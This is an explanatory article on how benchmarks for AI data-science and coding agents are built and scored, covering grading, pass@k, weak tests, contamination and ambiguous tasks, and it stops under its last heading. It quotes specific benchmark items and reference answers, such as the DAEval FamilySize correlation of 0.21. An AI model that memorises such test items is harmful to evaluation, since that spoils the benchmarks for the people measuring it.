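# Benchmarks for AI data-science agents: multi-step analysis compared with code-generation tests

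## How data-science benchmarks are built and scored

A data-science benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI system analyses data. The work of data science includes cleaning a table, checking whether two quantities move together, training a model to predict prices and drawing a chart for a report. Most of it involves writing code and explaining the output, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do both. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveys tests of these models and sorts them by who plans the work. In tests of assistants, a person has already fixed the plan and the model supplies a piece of code or an answer. In tests of agents, the model repeatedly runs code or another tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Few tests cover the cases in between,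 where a person corrects the agent as it works.

### The parts of a benchmark

A question about Titanic passengers shows the parts that nearly every benchmark has. It comes from DAEval, a set of 257 questions about data files that Hu, Zhao and colleagues published in *InfiAgent-DABench* (2024). The data are a CSV file, a plain-text table with one row per passenger. The task is to add the columns "SibSp" (siblings and spouses aboard) and "Parch" (parents and children aboard) to get "FamilySize", then compute the Pearson correlation between "FamilySize" and "Fare". The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The required output is the correlation, rounded to two decimals. The ground truth, or reference answer, is 0.21. The grader is a short program that extracts the number from the response and compares it with 0.21. The environment is the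 computer on which the model's code runs.

Benchmark makers combine these parts differently. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs several older benchmarks in one format, defines a task as data files, a prompt, a metric and descriptive labels. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as the starting state of a computer, an instruction and an evaluator program. These differences are mostly organizational, but the choices made within each part affect the score.

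Benchmark makers run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code from reaching anything outside. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built one because programs that models write are often wrong and could damage the host machine or leak data from it. In data analysis, an agent might also change the files it is meant to study. Nie and colleagues therefore give every attempt a fresh container with read-only data and a separate folder to write in, and a clean process grades the work afterwards. Rahman and colleagues provide a whole Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a browser, which the agent operates from screenshots. This is closer to how analysts work, but it also means that an agent can fail by clicking in the wrong place.

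If a task doesn't specify its required output precisely, an agent can do the work properly and still fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that asked the agent to write a script without giving a file path, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path. Strict output formats can also lower scores, because models often don't follow them. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 72.76% on DAEval when it had to format its own answers, and 78.99% when a second model reformatted them. With the same change, the weakest of the four models they compared rose from 6.23% to 38.67%.

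The source of the ground truth depends on the task. For an analysis question, somebody works out the answer beforehand. For a prediction task, the makers hold back part of the data, and the grader compares the model's predictions with the real values using a metric such as accuracy. Anthropic's guide sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge, a language model that grades against a written list of criteria, can handle a paragraph or a chart, but its verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human grading is the standard for checking the other two and costs the most. Most data-science benchmarks have relied on code, which *DSAEval* (2026) divides into unit tests, metric comparisons and exact matches. These methods work badly on problems with no single right solution,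 which are common in real analysis.

### Agents, scaffolds and repeated attempts

A language model only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs software called a scaffold, or harness, that passes on its instructions, runs its code, returns the output and keeps track of what has happened so far. In DAEval, the model writes a thought, names an action and supplies Python code. The scaffold runs the code in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation as an observation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

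A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on DAEval in three scaffolds, and it scored 78.99% in their own, 71.48% in AutoGen and 47.52% in XAgent. These are early results, and the best models of January 2026 scored about 92% on a corrected and filtered version of DAEval in the scaffold that Nie and colleagues built. But a comparison of models still means little unless they all use the same scaffold.

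Scores also vary from one attempt to the next, since models choose their words partly at random. The usual measure is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all problems. With k = 1 it is simply the share of problems solved by a single attempt. Chen and colleagues showed how to estimate it without wasting data. Generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that are correct. Then, for that problem,

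pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, contain no correct one. Suppose a model gets 3 attempts out of 10 right. Its pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut is to treat 0.30 as the true success rate and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues proved that this shortcut is biased.

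A pass@k score, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can depend heavily on k. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Later models passed both figures long ago. A high pass@100 is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Programmers can check with tests, but an analyst who wants to know a correlation usually has no known answer to check against, so pass@1 is the more realistic measure for data analysis. For agents that must be dependable, Anthropic's guide recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

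### Steps and subtasks

Makers of newer benchmarks often call their tasks "multi-step" to distinguish them from code-generation benchmarks, in which a model writes a program from a description and hidden tests check it. The label conflates having many steps with having many subtasks. A step is one action in an agent's run, such as executing a piece of code and reading its output. A subtask is a part of a request with its own required output, which later parts may depend on. A task can take many steps without having any subtasks, and a single step can produce several required outputs.

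*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) tests multi-step analysis but grades only the final answer. Its questions come from the payments company Adyen. One of the hard ones, about the fees that card networks charge, takes at least six steps across three or more sources, and the agent submits one short answer, which the grader marks right or wrong. An agent that goes wrong at the fifth step gets the same zero as one that never opened the files, so the score doesn't show where an agent failed. This rule also lowers scores on longer questions, because an agent that got each step right 90% of the time, independently, would answer only about 53% of six-step questions correctly.

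In one DAEval question about the Titanic file, the agent must sort the passengers into children, teenagers, adults and the elderly, and report the mean fare for each group. One short script produces all four means, and none depends on another, but Hu and colleagues count the answer as correct only if all four match the expected values.

Step counts are somewhat subjective. Rahman and colleagues rate difficulty partly by the number of steps (one or two for easy tasks, five or more for hard ones), but these are the stages a human expert sees in the analysis, and a capable model may write several of them into one script. The FamilySize question involves loading a file, adding two columns, computing a correlation and printing it, and the example run that Hu and colleagues publish does all this in one action. A better sign of length is whether the agent must see the results of earlier code before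 it can write the next part. Egg and colleagues aim for this in their hard questions, where the agent must first find the rules for a calculation in a manual.

Tasks with several stages do not always earn credit for each stage. Rahman and colleagues classify 56.7% of their tasks as multi-stage, but a task succeeds only if its final outputs satisfy its evaluator. In a small survey of 44 agent benchmarks, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a severe shortage of those that score single turns or milestones rather than whole runs.

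### One question in three forms

The FamilySize question illustrates the effect of these choices. In its real DAEval form, the model has to open the file, find the right columns, write code that runs and read off the result. The constraints have to rule out any further data cleaning, because an analyst who dropped incomplete rows could reach a different but defensible correlation. These constraints make the answer checkable, but they also remove most of the judgement from the task.

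The example run shows how little the resulting check covers. The code printed 0.20510382556972825, and the agent reported "approximately 0.205" and called this a weak positive correlation. A second model rewrote the answer as 0.21, which matched. The agent got no credit for describing the correlation as weak. The match also depended on the rounding convention, because 0.205 is a tie at two decimals, and rounding ties to the even digit would have given 0.20 and failed.

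The second form is an illustration, not a DAEval item. It recasts the question in the style of HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. The model receives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do:

```python
def family_fare_correlation(df):
    """Add SibSp and Parch to get each passenger's family size.
    Return the Pearson correlation between family size and Fare,
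    rounded to two decimals."""
```

Hidden unit tests then run the finished function on small invented tables. One table might hold three passengers with SibSp values 0, 1, 1, Parch values 0, 0, 1 and fares of 10, 20 and 30. The fare rises by 10 with each additional family member, so the function should return a correlation of 1.0. A function that left out either family column would return 0.87 and fail. A second table with the fares reversed should give −1.0.

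This form is a good check of whether a program is correct. Any correct program passes however the model wrote it, which is why Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparing a program's text with a reference solution. Using several tables also makes a wrong program very unlikely to pass by luck. But the model never opens the passenger file, and the number 0.21 never appears. The model doesn't have to discover the column names, notice a missing fare or judge whether a result makes sense.

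The third form, also an illustration, turns the question into a request with three dependent subtasks, following the pattern of prompts in which Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2025), in *DataSciBench*, require a named output file for every part:

1. Clean the passenger file by removing duplicate rows and rows with no fare, and save the result as `clean.csv`.
2. Using `clean.csv`, compute "FamilySize" and its correlation with "Fare", and save the number as `result.csv`.
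3. Using both files, draw fare against family size, save the chart as `chart.png`, and write a paragraph explaining the result.

Here the agent's early decisions affect its later outputs. Suppose it also deletes every passenger whose age is unknown, a common habit but a mistake here because the question doesn't involve age. The table is then wrong, the chart shows the wrong passengers, and the correlation may be wrong even though the code that computed it is correct. The grader's designer has to decide whether to compare the correlation with the reference number, which penalizes one mistake twice, or with the number that follows from the agent's own table, which credits the method but takes more work to check. The reference number may also no longer be 0.21, because the cleaning rule has changed.

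This is the only one of the three forms that tests whether the agent can carry work forward from one file to the next, or that gives any credit for explanation. A good paragraph might point out that a single Titanic ticket could cover a whole family, so fares would rise with family size even if nobody paid more per head. This form is also harder to grade. Code can check the table and the number, but the chart and the paragraph need a person or an LLM judge. Hu and colleagues left charts out of DAEval for this reason. The request still tells the agent what to do and in what order, unlike a vague question from an employer.

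All three forms are small by current standards. The solution in the example run took four lines of code. The 344 tasks in *AgenticDataBench* (2026) average 113.6 lines of solution code and 493.4 MB of data.

Benchmark makers have developed five main designs: short programs checked by tests, questions about a data file with one checkable answer, experiments judged only by their final result, requests scored subtask by subtask, and long analyses taken from real work. They disagree about whether code-generation scores predict performance on complex analysis, what makes long analyses fail, and whether the answer keys and graders are sound.

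## The case for short programs checked by tests

Analysts do most of their work in code. To join two tables or fit a regression, an analyst writes a few lines that call a library, a package of ready-made functions such as pandas (for tables) or SciPy (for statistics). A model that can't write those lines can't do the analysis, so it makes sense to test whether it can write them. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *DS-1000* that the skill these libraries demand keeps many people out of data science, and that models able to write the code could lower the barrier.

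Another advantage of short programs is that tests can grade them. Chen and colleagues supported the use of tests over text comparison by showing that wrong programs from Codex often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of text overlap. Hidden tests avoid this problem, cost very little and need no human marker or LLM judge. If a test is too weak, someone can write a better one and rerun the old programs.

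Few researchers claim that a good code score alone shows that a model can analyse data. Lai and colleagues wrote only that their results pointed to models' potential to help. *DSCodeBench*, by Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, comes closer by calling each of its problems "a substantial, end-to-end data science task", although each one asks for a function whose inputs and outputs the prompt specifies. The stronger belief comes mostly from how people interpret the scores, for example when a manager takes a high coding score as a sign that a model can handle the company's sales data.

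### Weak tests and leaked problems

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where programmers publish code, including solutions to well-known exercises. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Some of the problems resemble simple interview questions. One asks for a list with 1 added to every number, and Codex got it right on 90% of attempts. Another supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three letters, and asks for the function that unscrambles it. Codex solved that one on about one attempt in 200.

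*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 beginners' exercises, usually one sentence long, with three tests each. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), the tests are part of the prompt, so the model is given what the grader will check.

Such thin test suites let wrong programs pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval in which a function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep order. The output happened to be in order for every HumanEval input, so the program passed.

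Their remedy, EvalPlus, produces many more inputs for the same problems. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes difficult inputs. A program then makes many variants of each one, for instance by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list, and discards any that break the problem's rules, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one. EvalPlus runs the candidate program and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. By their count, HumanEval went from 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. The largest drop in pass rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model got, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

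This is good evidence that researchers can repair a weak test suite and that the repair matters. But extra inputs only catch a program that disagrees with the reference solution, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

Better tests don't help with contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that evaluators can use only problems published after a model's training data ended. By May 2024 it held 511 problems from contests since May 2023, with about 17 tests each. Several models scored much lower on problems published after about the time their training data ended. GPT-4o, for example, did worse on problems published starting in November 2023, the month its makers gave as the end of its training data.

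Jain and colleagues simplified grading by leaving out contest problems that accept more than one correct answer. This matters little for programming contests, but the same rule would exclude much of data analysis, because two competent analysts can clean the same table differently.

### Tests for data-science code

DS-1000 brought the approach to data science. Lai and colleagues turned 451 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, into 1,000 problems across seven libraries. Five of them spent about 1,200 hours on the work. The reference solutions average 3.6 lines. Problems average only 1.6 tests because a test input may be a whole table or a trained model, which takes effort to write.

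DS-1000 found that a few careful tests can be enough to grade a program. It compared the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,800 programs written by Codex. Only 1.8% of the programs that passed were wrong, and only 0.5% of those that failed were right. About a fifth of the problems also restrict how the program may work. Some forbid loops, because a loop over a large table can be very slow.

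DS-1000 also has a sensible way to grade random output. One question asks for random numbers from a particular distribution, so correct programs will return different numbers. The grader runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution, and accepts the program if its numbers are close enough to the reference sample.

Lai and colleagues wrote many of the 1,000 problems by altering the originals, so that models couldn't simply recite answers. A trial on 20 exercises from numpy-100, which people have copied thousands of times on GitHub, showed the need for this. Codex solved 72.5% of the original exercises, but 23.6% after the researchers changed what the exercises asked for without making them harder (the 99th element instead of the 100th, for example). In 36% of cases it gave the answer to the original question.

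Codex scored 43.3% on DS-1000 in 2022. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 45.1% when Ouyang and colleagues later tested it. The small difference probably reflects the format more than the models. Models taking DS-1000 must fill a gap in existing code, and Ouyang and colleagues found that they often returned nothing, or code that didn't fit. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model tested scored 0.5% and the next size up scored 32.3%, a wide difference that looks like a formatting failure. The verdict on each program was objective, but the overall score was a poor guide to how well these models write data-science code.

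BigCodeBench is a broader set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 62 libraries. The solutions average 10 lines, and each task has an average of 5.6 tests. The tests cover 99% of the code's branches, which are the alternative routes a program can take at each condition. DataSciBench, which scores an analysis subtask by subtask, borrows some of its prompts from BigCodeBench.

High coverage did not make the tests fair. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study in which models argue about code before a judge model, re-reviewed all 1,140 tasks to get a clean set of problems. Its automated review flagged faults in 646 of them (57%), and some had several. The most common fault, in 552 tasks, was a description with two or more reasonable readings. In 358 tasks the tests crashed or demanded something impossible, and in 243 a dummy program could pass them. One task asks for a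 forecast from an ARIMA model, a standard tool for data that change over time, but doesn't specify the model's order, which determines how much of the past it uses. Valid forecasts therefore fail, and more tests alone wouldn't have fixed this because the description is incomplete. The project repaired 768 tasks and dropped four that it couldn't fix without choosing one reading over another.

Ouyang and colleagues built DSCodeBench to replace DS-1000's short solutions and limited tests. They took lines of code from DS-1000 solutions and popular Stack Overflow answers and searched GitHub for each line, which gave them 807,198 candidate snippets. A program then turned each snippet into a standalone function, adding missing pieces and removing anything that read or wrote files. They kept only functions that came from projects with at least ten GitHub stars, made at least three library calls and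 ran successfully on at least one trial input, which left 7,623. A language model wrote a script for each function to generate random test inputs, and revised it up to five times until every input ran without an error. This cut the pool to 2,407. A model wrote a description for each of the final 1,000 problems, and four of the researchers checked and edited the results by hand.

The finished problems have solutions averaging 22.5 lines and 200 tests each. The method treats whatever the GitHub function returns as the correct output for each test. If the original programmer computed a statistic wrongly and the checks missed the error, a model that computed the statistic correctly would fail.

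GPT-4o came first among the ten models tested, solving 39.2% of the problems with one attempt. The best open model solved 22.9%. On about a tenth of the problems, GPT-4o's program passed some tests and failed others, and some of those programs might have passed a benchmark with only one or two tests. Scores varied a lot by library. GPT-4o solved 59.1% of the problems for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 36.6% for pandas. It solved only 21.0% for Matplotlib and 14.1% for Seaborn, the two charting libraries, where the grader requires a similarity score above 50%.

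These figures come from the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. In the 2025 preprint of *DSCodeBench*, GPT-4o solved only 20.2%. The descriptions averaged 276 words in the preprint and 474 in the published version, which adds a part explaining the function's logic. For example, the description of a function that scores how well two sets of data match now includes steps such as rescaling both inputs and then multiplying them in a particular way. Other things may have changed between the versions, but the most likely reason for the near doubling is that the model now gets the method in advance, whereas choosing the method is a large part of the work in real analysis.

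The averages below come mostly from a comparison that Ouyang and colleagues compiled. Descriptions and solutions have both grown a good deal since 2021.

| Benchmark | Problems | Words per description | Tests per problem | Lines per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| MBPP | 974 | 15.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 140.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 147.8 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
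| LiveCodeBench | 511 | 278.0 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| DSCodeBench | 1,000 | 474.0 | 200.0 | 22.5 |

### NaturalCodeBench and requests from real users

Unlike these benchmarks, *NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from requests that people typed to an AI model. The requests came from users of CodeGeeX, an online coding assistant, who had agreed to share their data for research. The benchmark has 402 problems, 201 in Python and 201 in Java. General software is the largest group, with 132 problems, followed by data science with 100. Most of the requests were in Chinese, so the researchers translated them into English and tested every model in both Chinese and English. The team published 140 problems and kept the other 262 secret to prevent contamination.

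The descriptions average 78.3 words, and some of the problems involve files. DSCodeBench excludes such problems. One data-science request provides a folder of CSV files, one per city, with a temperature for each day of 2022, and asks for a new file with each city's highest temperature and its date. In one test, the file for a city has three days at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the program must write a file with the right headings and the row "city1,30,2022-01-03". The program has to find the files, read them, take each city's name from its filename and save a correct table, which is close to a small office task. The request also specifies nearly every decision in advance, including the column names, the use of whole numbers for temperatures and the need to list every date if several days tie.

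Writing tests for problems like this takes a long time, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 draft them. GPT-4 wrote a solution, which programmers corrected. It then used the problem and the corrected solution to write ten tests, six to exercise as much of the code as possible and four to try extreme values. The programmers corrected these too, leaving an average of about 9.3 tests per problem. GPT-4 often couldn't create the input files, so the programmers made those, and problems with files have fewer tests.

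To measure the time saved, the team asked five programmers to write solutions and tests for the same five problems, first by hand and then with GPT-4's drafts. The work took an average of 175.9 minutes by hand and 40.0 minutes with the drafts, and the two sets of tests covered about the same share of the code. The second round was probably faster partly because the programmers had already solved every problem once, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a saving of more than two hours.

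Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested 39 models. GPT-4 scored highest, solving 52.8% of the 262 secret problems with one attempt at each and about 70% with 50 attempts at each. The best open model, DeepSeek-Coder, scored 43.0%. The team also compared the models' ranking with their ranking on HumanEval, which is relevant to whether code scores predict other abilities. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

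### The requests that the filter drops

Over 80% of the requests the team collected did not make it into the benchmark. GPT-3.5 first screened them with a prompt that required each request to contain a task, have input and output types that were easy to find, and have "no randomness or uncertainty". People then reviewed the remaining requests by the same criteria, though the paper states these more strictly, requiring a single definite output for a given input.

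Some of the rejected requests would not have been useful in any benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention users who only wanted to know what a built-in function does and others who never made their aims clear. They don't count the rejected requests by reason, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many were ambiguous.

Still, the last condition is a bad fit for data analysis. A request to find out why sales fell in March has no single correct output. Sorting customers into groups often involves randomness, because common grouping methods start from randomly chosen points. A request to "remove the outliers" depends on what counts as an outlier, so an analyst would have to choose a rule and defend it, or ask. Requests like these are common, and handling them well is much of an analyst's job. A benchmark that leaves them out can show that a model writes correct code once somebody has settled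 the question, but not whether the model would settle it sensibly.

Tests can handle requests with random output. DS-1000, for example, uses a statistical test to check random numbers. Open-ended requests are harder to test, and DS-1000 also avoids them. Lai and colleagues excluded more than half of the Stack Overflow questions they considered because the questions asked for an explanation. They warned of a "streetlight effect" in the field, in which researchers work on problems that are easy to grade even if they aren't the useful ones.

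The filter also missed some ambiguity. One NaturalCodeBench problem asks for the periods in which a share price "consistently fluctuated" within a given percentage. In one test, the price goes 100, 110, 120, 130 over four days and the limit is 10%. GPT-4's draft gave the first three days, and the programmers corrected it to all four because no single day's change exceeds 10%. But the price rises by 30% over those four days. It is at least as natural to read the request as asking when the price stays within 10% of where it started. An analyst who read it that way would stop after the second day and fail the test.

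*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with hidden tests in general. A problem's written description often doesn't determine what the tests require, so a program can pass them without being correct in the ordinary sense, or fail them without being wrong.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

HumanEval and MBPP, the oldest of these benchmarks, can no longer separate the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that the leading models score 95% or above on both, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the data. The two benchmarks still have some use for testing weaker models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train models from scratch, includes both in its coding benchmarks.

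Adding tests didn't keep HumanEval useful for long either. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) judges that HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests, is near its ceiling for the strongest models and has probably leaked into training data. Kadam bases this on an experiment with ten methods for making models write better code. For the two models that initially wrote the most correct programs, almost every method lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. None of the methods made a clear difference on contest problems published after the models were trained. So the methods probably didn't make the models worse at programming. They may have lowered the scores by pulling the models away from partly memorized answers.

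LiveCodeBench uses dated problems to try to prevent this, but that only works while somebody keeps adding new ones. The problems in its sixth version stop in April 2025. Kadam treats LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as legacy benchmarks, useful mainly for comparison with older results.

BigCodeBench leaves models more room to improve. *Vibe Coding* reports that they remain far below the human baseline of 97%. The benchmark itself may cause some of that gap because many of its task descriptions are ambiguous, although the people who scored 97% evidently handled most of them. The published results described above for DS-1000, DSCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench all come from models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would very likely score higher.

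A repaired benchmark can also become too easy to separate the strongest systems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a corrected version of a benchmark in which agents work on larger software tasks. Its makers had already checked the tasks for faults, but strong agents then exposed 39 more faulty ones by writing reasonable solutions that the tests rejected. The makers rewrote the instructions to match the tests, which they left unchanged. On the corrected set, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks. The benchmark still separates cheaper and smaller systems, which solve between 87.2% and 97.5% of all tasks and between 52.9% and 88.2% of the hard ones.

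*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also recommends a modest use for a test that the best models have nearly solved: rerunning it whenever an agent's software changes. This would work for data science too. If an agent suddenly fails a three-line pandas problem that every recent model can solve, the most likely cause is a fault in its scaffold, which a set of short programs with tests will reveal within minutes.

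## The case for questions about a data file with one checkable answer

Most programming tests never give the model a data file, so they skip the step where an analyst finds out what the data contain. The benchmarks Text2Analysis and DAEval start with a real table and a question about it, and they are meant to let a program check the answers.

It is hard to write questions that are both realistic and limited to one checkable answer, because people often ask vague questions about their own data, and a vague question can have several good answers. Text2Analysis includes vague questions and prepares a list of suitable answers for each. DAEval adds conditions to every question until only one answer counts as correct.

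### Vague requests in Text2Analysis

*Text2Analysis* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier tests with tables covered only a small part of data analysis. Those tests mostly asked for operations that a SQL database query can do, such as filtering rows or adding up a column. These operations are enough to describe what happened, but analysts also have to explain why, predict what comes next and recommend what to do.

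The benchmark has 2,249 queries with reference results, drawn from 347 tables. The queries cover four types of task. Rudimentary operations are SQL-like. Basic insights are seven patterns that a program can look for, such as a rising trend, an outlier, or one item that is at least as large as all the others combined. Forecasting tasks require predictions of future values, and chart tasks require a line, bar, scatter or pie chart. No task requires a recommendation.

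Some of the queries are deliberately unclear, which He and colleagues define as leaving out something the code needs. "Which brand has the highest total sales in 2023?" is clear because it gives the column (sales) and the aggregation, or way of combining the values (a total). Without "total", the question could mean the average sale or the largest single one. "Which brand had the best overall in 2023?" leaves out the column too. A forecasting query can omit the column to forecast or how far ahead to go, and a chart query can omit the chart type or what belongs on each axis.

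The researchers left out details that people rarely mention and that have a usual default, such as a confidence level. They also set aside two harder kinds of vagueness. One is an ambiguous word, such as "price" when the table has both a unit price and a total price, and the other is a request that states only a goal, as in their example "What should I do if I want to get more profits".

He and colleagues took the accepted answers for each unclear query from clear queries they had already collected for the same table. They reasoned that these clear queries represented what people most often want to know, because they came from real users or real data. The test therefore partly measures whether an agent can guess a common intention. A sensible answer that nobody had thought of would fail, and so would an agent that asked the user what they meant, which is often the best thing to do.

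### Five ways to write a question

Each item needs a table, a query, some code and a result, and few people can write all of that quickly. The team used language models to fill in whichever parts were missing:

1. Nine experts started from real tables and queries. A model drafted the code, and the experts corrected it.
2. The team collected working code and tables from the major data-analysis libraries. GPT-4 wrote a query to fit each piece of code, people checked it, and the team changed some of the code's settings to get more queries.
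3. Some older datasets had tables and charts but no queries. The team filled in code templates to reproduce the charts, and a model wrote the queries.
4. For new tables, a model imitated existing items about similar tables.
5. To make unclear queries, the team chose a detail to delete from a clear query, and a model rewrote the query without it.

These methods save a lot of expert time, but a question written to fit existing code probably differs from one a person would ask about a table. Code published with a library demonstrates what the library does well, so a question written to match it has a neat answer.

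Seven experts then checked a random sample of 100 items. They judged 96% of the queries, 89% of the code and 88% of the results to be correct. If the sample is typical, a perfect model would be marked wrong on about one query in eight because the reference result is wrong.

### How many queries did GPT-4 solve?

He and colleagues gave each model one attempt to write a program for each query, with no chance to look at the output. The prompt contained the table, the permitted libraries and the required output format. By contrast, the experts who built the benchmark had a debugging tool. When their code failed, it passed the error message to a language model, which tried again.

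The checker is stricter than a human reader but allows for harmless differences. It rounds numbers to two decimals, ignores row order unless the query requires sorting, and treats a single-cell table as a plain value. For charts, the program reports the chart type and the columns on each axis, and the checker compares those with the reference instead of examining the image. This makes charts checkable, but a chart with unreadable labels would pass.

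The scores need care because Text2Analysis defines pass@1 in an unusual way. Elsewhere, pass@1 is the share of all problems that a single attempt solves. He and colleagues use two measures:

executable code ratio = programs that run / all queries

pass@1 = correct programs / programs that run

GPT-4's program ran on 69.46% of the queries, and 41.01% of the programs that ran were correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all queries that it solved, 0.6946 × 0.4101, or about 28.5%. A reader who took the 41.01% for an ordinary pass@1 would overestimate GPT-4 by more than 12 points. The same multiplication works for each type of task:

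| GPT-4 on Text2Analysis | Programs that ran | Correct, of those that ran | Correct, of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary operations | 86.76% | 56.82% | 49.3% |
| Basic insights | 71.41% | 7.31% | 5.2% |
| Forecasting | 5.13% | 35.71% | 1.8% |
| Chart generation | 79.62% | 54.36% | 43.3% |
| All tasks | 69.46% | 41.01% | 28.5% |

The definition can also distort comparisons between models, because a model can raise its pass@1 by writing programs that crash on the hard queries. Two versions of StarChat, an open coding model, both have an overall pass@1 of 32.88%, but one wrote programs that ran on 39.60% of the queries and the other on 60.06%. They therefore solved about 13.0% and 19.7% of all queries. On basic insights, CodeGen2.5, another open coding model, has a pass@1 of 18.56%, more than twice GPT-4's, but each solved about 5.2% of the queries because far fewer of CodeGen2.5's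 programs ran. He and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the highest pass rate on every task, but their results for basic insights contradict this.

The forecasting figures are the least reliable because they contradict each other. The percentages in the main results fit a set of 273 forecasting queries, on which GPT-4 wrote 14 programs that ran and 5 that were correct. Elsewhere, He and colleagues give a forecasting pass rate of 14%, and in another place they put both the executable ratio and the pass rate below 1%. By any of these figures, GPT-4 failed most forecasting queries.

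Requiring an exact match is a harsh test for a forecast, because a different but reasonable method gives different numbers. He and colleagues therefore also withheld the last part of each forecasting table and compared the predictions with the real values. The correlation averaged 0.10 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the real values, so its forecasts were poor as well as different from the expected answers.

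GPT-4's pass rate on clear chart queries was 86%, and it fell by 25% when the query didn't mention the numerical column to plot. This is good evidence that a model can write the code and still fail to infer what a user probably wants to see.

In more than half of the forecasting failures, GPT-4 passed the forecasting library a wrong setting or one that doesn't exist. Programmers often make such mistakes and fix them after reading the error message. The test didn't let GPT-4 do this, so its forecasting scores probably understate what it could have done with a few more tries.

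### DAEval and the closed question

Hu and colleagues objected that code tests such as DS-1000 only ask a model to fill in a small piece of code. With DAEval, they wanted to test an agent on the whole job, including planning, running code, fixing errors and drawing a conclusion. The agent can correct itself as often as it needs to before answering.

The 257 questions concern 52 CSV files from GitHub, which average about 9,640 rows and 10.6 columns. Together the questions require 461 separate values, which Hu and colleagues call subquestions. The team interviewed professional data analysts to get a list of key concepts, such as correlation analysis, outlier detection and machine learning. GPT-3.5 described each file, and GPT-4 used the description and the concepts to write questions, starting with simple ones.

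Hu and colleagues' questions were open-ended at first, and they considered having GPT-4 grade the answers. In a test on 119 questions, human experts and GPT-4 rated the same answers from 0 (barely addressed the problem) to 3 (completely solved it). Their ratings matched only about 67% of the time, so Hu and colleagues decided that GPT-4 wasn't good enough to be the judge. This measure is fairly strict, because it counts a 2 from one side and a 3 from the other as a disagreement. But it would be hard to rank models with similar scores using a grader that differs from experts on a third of the answers.

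They instead made each question closed-form, meaning that only one answer in one format counts as correct. In a method they call format-prompting, they gave GPT-4 each open question and told it to add constraints, which specify how to do the analysis, and a format, which specifies how to write the answer. The constraints had to be complete enough "that the students don't need to do any assumption". A short program can then extract the answer and compare it with the label, as in the FamilySize example.

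Even a question with one correct answer needs a fixed answer format. In *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), four agents independently answered each DAEval question and returned the result as a table. On average, 2.32 of the 3.66 usable answers were correct, but in 63.9% of cases no two tables matched. Much of the difference must have been in the layout, because each question has only one correct set of values. A majority vote among the tables did no better than picking one at random.

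### What the constraints remove

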